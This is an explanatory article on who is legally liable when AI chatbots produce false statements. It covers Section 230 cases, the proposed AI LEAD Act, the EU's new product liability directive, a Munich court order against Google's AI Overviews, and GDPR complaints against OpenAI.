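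When a model invents a statement, it is hard to decide who is responsible for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* goes through the candidates. The user asked the question but didn't write the answer, the developer built the model but didn't choose the particular words, and the model isn't a legal person. Reason reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the law doesn't protect the company behind a chatbot.

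Developers can argue that a model only remixes text that other people wrote. Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail if the accuser proves that the false claim didn't exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. It also cites Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and are still liable for defamation.

In March 2026, a court considered a closely related issue in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The victims alleged that scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images for advertisers. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that the scammers had inspired the generated language but it was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs alleged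 only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements.

Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests reading the pair to mean that Section 230 doesn't protect newly generated text but may still protect text a model copies word for word. On that reading, Google would have little protection for Gemma's story about Blackburn and the state trooper, which had no source. It would have more if a chatbot had quoted a false newspaper article. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June. Their argument that Meta helped write the false advertisements in effect made their case a securities fraud claim, which federal law didn't let them pursue under state law.

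Some defendants don't rely on Section 230. Character.AI hadn't raised it in the suit that Fortune described in October 2025, and Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many early chatbot cases depend on other issues. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to explicitly exclude generative AI from Section 230's protection, but it didn't become law.

### Reputation and the AI LEAD Act

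Even if a chatbot is a product and Section 230 doesn't apply, American product liability mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, so a defamed dentist normally has to sue for defamation. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution lets states set their own standard for defamation of private individuals as long as they don't impose liability without fault. Later decisions leave some doubt about whether that limit covers purely private matters, but a false claim that a dentist lost her licence for fraud would probably count as a matter of public concern.

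In September 2025, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, introduced a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would go further than existing product law. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. If a claimant used it to recover for a defamatory answer without proving fault, the developer would certainly cite *Gertz*. The court would then have to address whether a chatbot's output is speech, the question Conway put off.

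The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and hadn't become law by early December 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled part of the American argument by legislation. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985, expressly makes software, including AI systems, a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

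Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, so a chatbot released in 2025 stays under the old rules. But a substantial change to an existing product, including one made through an update, can bring it under the new rules. Developers replace their models so often that the new rules may soon cover most commercial chatbots.

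A directive binds states, not companies, so an injured person sues under the national law that implements it. Germany's cabinet approved its implementing bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its courts normally can't apply the directive directly against a private developer, but they must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as possible. Anyone planning a claim can check the country concerned in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, which lists the implementing laws each state has reported.

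A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the consumer-expectation test, but it depends on what people are entitled to expect, so a developer can't lower the standard by getting everyone used to errors. Makers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a state has removed that defence. It would be hard to use for hallucination, because developers themselves describe the problem in public.

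The biggest change for claimants is how they prove a case. A patient poisoned after following a chatbot's dosing advice, for example, could present the conversation and her medical records. If her evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

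Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but they would still help her considerably, because she could never reconstruct why the model produced that number.

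The directive covers only certain losses, however, and only those of individuals.

| What the false answer leads to | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| A patient takes a dangerous dose and is hospitalised | Yes, including lost earnings |
| A wrong command deletes someone's family photographs | Yes |
| A wrong command deletes a company's accounts | No, because the data is professional |
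| An investor loses savings after a made-up profit figure | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Patients leave a dentist falsely accused of fraud | No, neither for her reputation nor for her lost income |
| The same dentist develops a medically recognised depression | Arguably, because psychological injury counts |

Legislators left out reputational harm and purely financial loss because claims for them might be unlimited. Product liability developed around physical accidents, which usually injure a limited number of people. But one false sentence about a company can lose money for its shareholders, suppliers and staff, and the developer would have to compensate all of them even if it had done nothing wrong. European countries leave most such losses to contract, defamation and privacy law, which have their own limits.

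Developers will also have an argument much like the one about mushrooms. The directive's preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could compare its chatbot's answer to that column. But the newspaper only carried advice that a columnist had written, while the chatbot's software produces the advice itself. A European court will probably have to decide whether that difference matters.

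The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's output. It could have covered losses that the product rules leave out, wherever national law compensates them. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People with damaged reputations therefore still depend mostly on national law, which can help them.

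### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, someone typed the name of Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, into Google, which suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", followed by claims that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps, and often changed its name. The source listed first was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

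The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process the complaint at that address, so the two companies resubmitted it through its online form. A search eight days later produced a similar summary. The wording later improved, and newer summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

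On 28 May, the regional court LG München I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It applied a German rule under which anyone who directly causes an unlawful interference with another's rights must stop it, whether or not they were at fault. For example, a landowner whose tree roots grow into a neighbour's drain may have to remove them even if the landowner was not careless.

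Google relied on earlier decisions by Germany's highest civil court that protect search engines until someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges found that those decisions didn't apply because the summaries had their own wording and structure, including a list of things customers should do, and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges also reasoned that if Google weren't responsible for those claims, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made them.

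The judges also rejected the argument that sensible users know to check the links. They compared a summary to a newspaper's front page, which has to be fair to people who read no further, and said the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every source. They added that Google could compare its summaries with their source pages, and that people don't need AI summaries to use the internet.

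Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and the theory of liability unusual. That theory does not imply malice. PPC Land reports that when the judges weighed Google's freedom of expression, they gave less weight to the negative opinion about the publisher because an algorithm had produced it and it was not anybody's conviction. So the court held Google responsible for a statement while accepting that it didn't express what anyone at Google thought.

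The ruling is also only an interim order to stop. It awards no damages, for which German law normally requires intent or negligence. The publishers had warned Google, and the judges left open whether a duty to check arises only after such a warning. They also refused two of the requested prohibitions. One was against claiming that the publisher worked with a debt collector, which they didn't think was damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other was against a statement that appeared in neither summary.

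German courts have not treated every AI Overview as Google's own statement. Four days later, a Berlin court considered summaries that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reports that the court rejected the trademark claim because it saw the summaries as a search format, noting that they stayed close to the linked results. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary, but dismissed a surgeon's case because the summary was not false.

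Google said in June that it would appeal, and called the errors "specific and narrow" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). The part of the judgment about invented claims looks most likely to survive, because nobody but Google can be the source of a statement that exists only in its summary. The suggestion that a summary is Google's own because of its wording and layout is more vulnerable on appeal, because it could also apply to an accurate summary of someone else's false article.

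### False answers as inaccurate personal data

The Munich judges didn't apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it protects people, not companies. An individual in the publisher's position could use it. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors about themselves corrected or erased.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two such complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it by also blocking other information about the person. Austria's regulator passed the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish regulator began handling it that September.

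The other complaint is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb complained to Norway's regulator in March 2025. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model. Neither complaint was known to have led to a decision against OpenAI by early December 2026.

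The two sides disagree about what the "data" is. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so a person can demand correction of an answer but not of the model. Filtering the output would then be enough. noyb's view could require developers to retrain models, which is far more expensive. European regulators working together on ChatGPT concluded in a 2024 report that the easiest fix, telling users about possible errors, isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy rule.

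Only some GDPR measures require fault. A regulator can order a company to correct data whether or not the company was at fault, but the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a fine requires intent or negligence. Later that month it held that compensation also depends on fault, though the company has to prove it wasn't at fault. A journalist who reads that a regulator has acted against a chatbot developer therefore needs to know whether it issued an order or a fine.

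### Whether strict liability is a good idea

The case for strict liability begins with the victims. A patient harmed by a dose that a chatbot made up is just as injured if the developer was careful. She can't insure against chatbot errors as cheaply as the developer can, and she has no access to the emails and test results she might need to prove fault.

Strict liability may also encourage testing. When liability depends on what a developer knew, the developer has an incentive not to test, as Henderson and colleagues described. A strictly liable developer pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the errors, so it gains by finding them before they cause harm.

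The main argument against strict liability is that it can suppress useful answers, because the developer pays for all the harm from wrong answers but collects only part of the value of right ones. For example, a medical chatbot might earn its developer $1 million a year and cause $1.5 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, the developer owes nothing and keeps it running. Under strict liability, the developer loses $500,000 a year and shuts it down. If users gain only $200,000 beyond what they pay, shutting it down is the right result, because the total benefits of $1.2 million are smaller than the harm. But if users gain $2 million beyond what they pay, the public loses a service whose total benefits of $3 million are twice the harm.

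A claim that Google could easily pay could bankrupt a small developer. If only the largest companies can afford the insurance, strict liability might protect them from competition. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman says lawsuits could "extinguish the AI industry", though he thinks it equally possible that early victories like Garcia's will come to nothing. The EU directive reduces this burden slightly. It exempts non-commercial open-source software, and it allows a manufacturer that uses a small supplier's software to agree not to recover the cost of a claim from that supplier. Neither provision helps a small company that sells its own chatbot to the public.

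The case for strict liability therefore depends on the use. It is strongest for a product sold to give medical advice, where errors cause physical injury, the developer can charge for the risk, and a user who gets no answer can ask a professional. It is weakest for a general chatbot's remarks about any of millions of people, because the easiest way to avoid liability would be to stop answering questions about them, and that would also withhold true answers that a voter or a worried parent needs. An order like the one in Munich is a better fit for those remarks, because it makes the company stop repeating a falsehood it has been told about without making it pay for errors it couldn't have foreseen.
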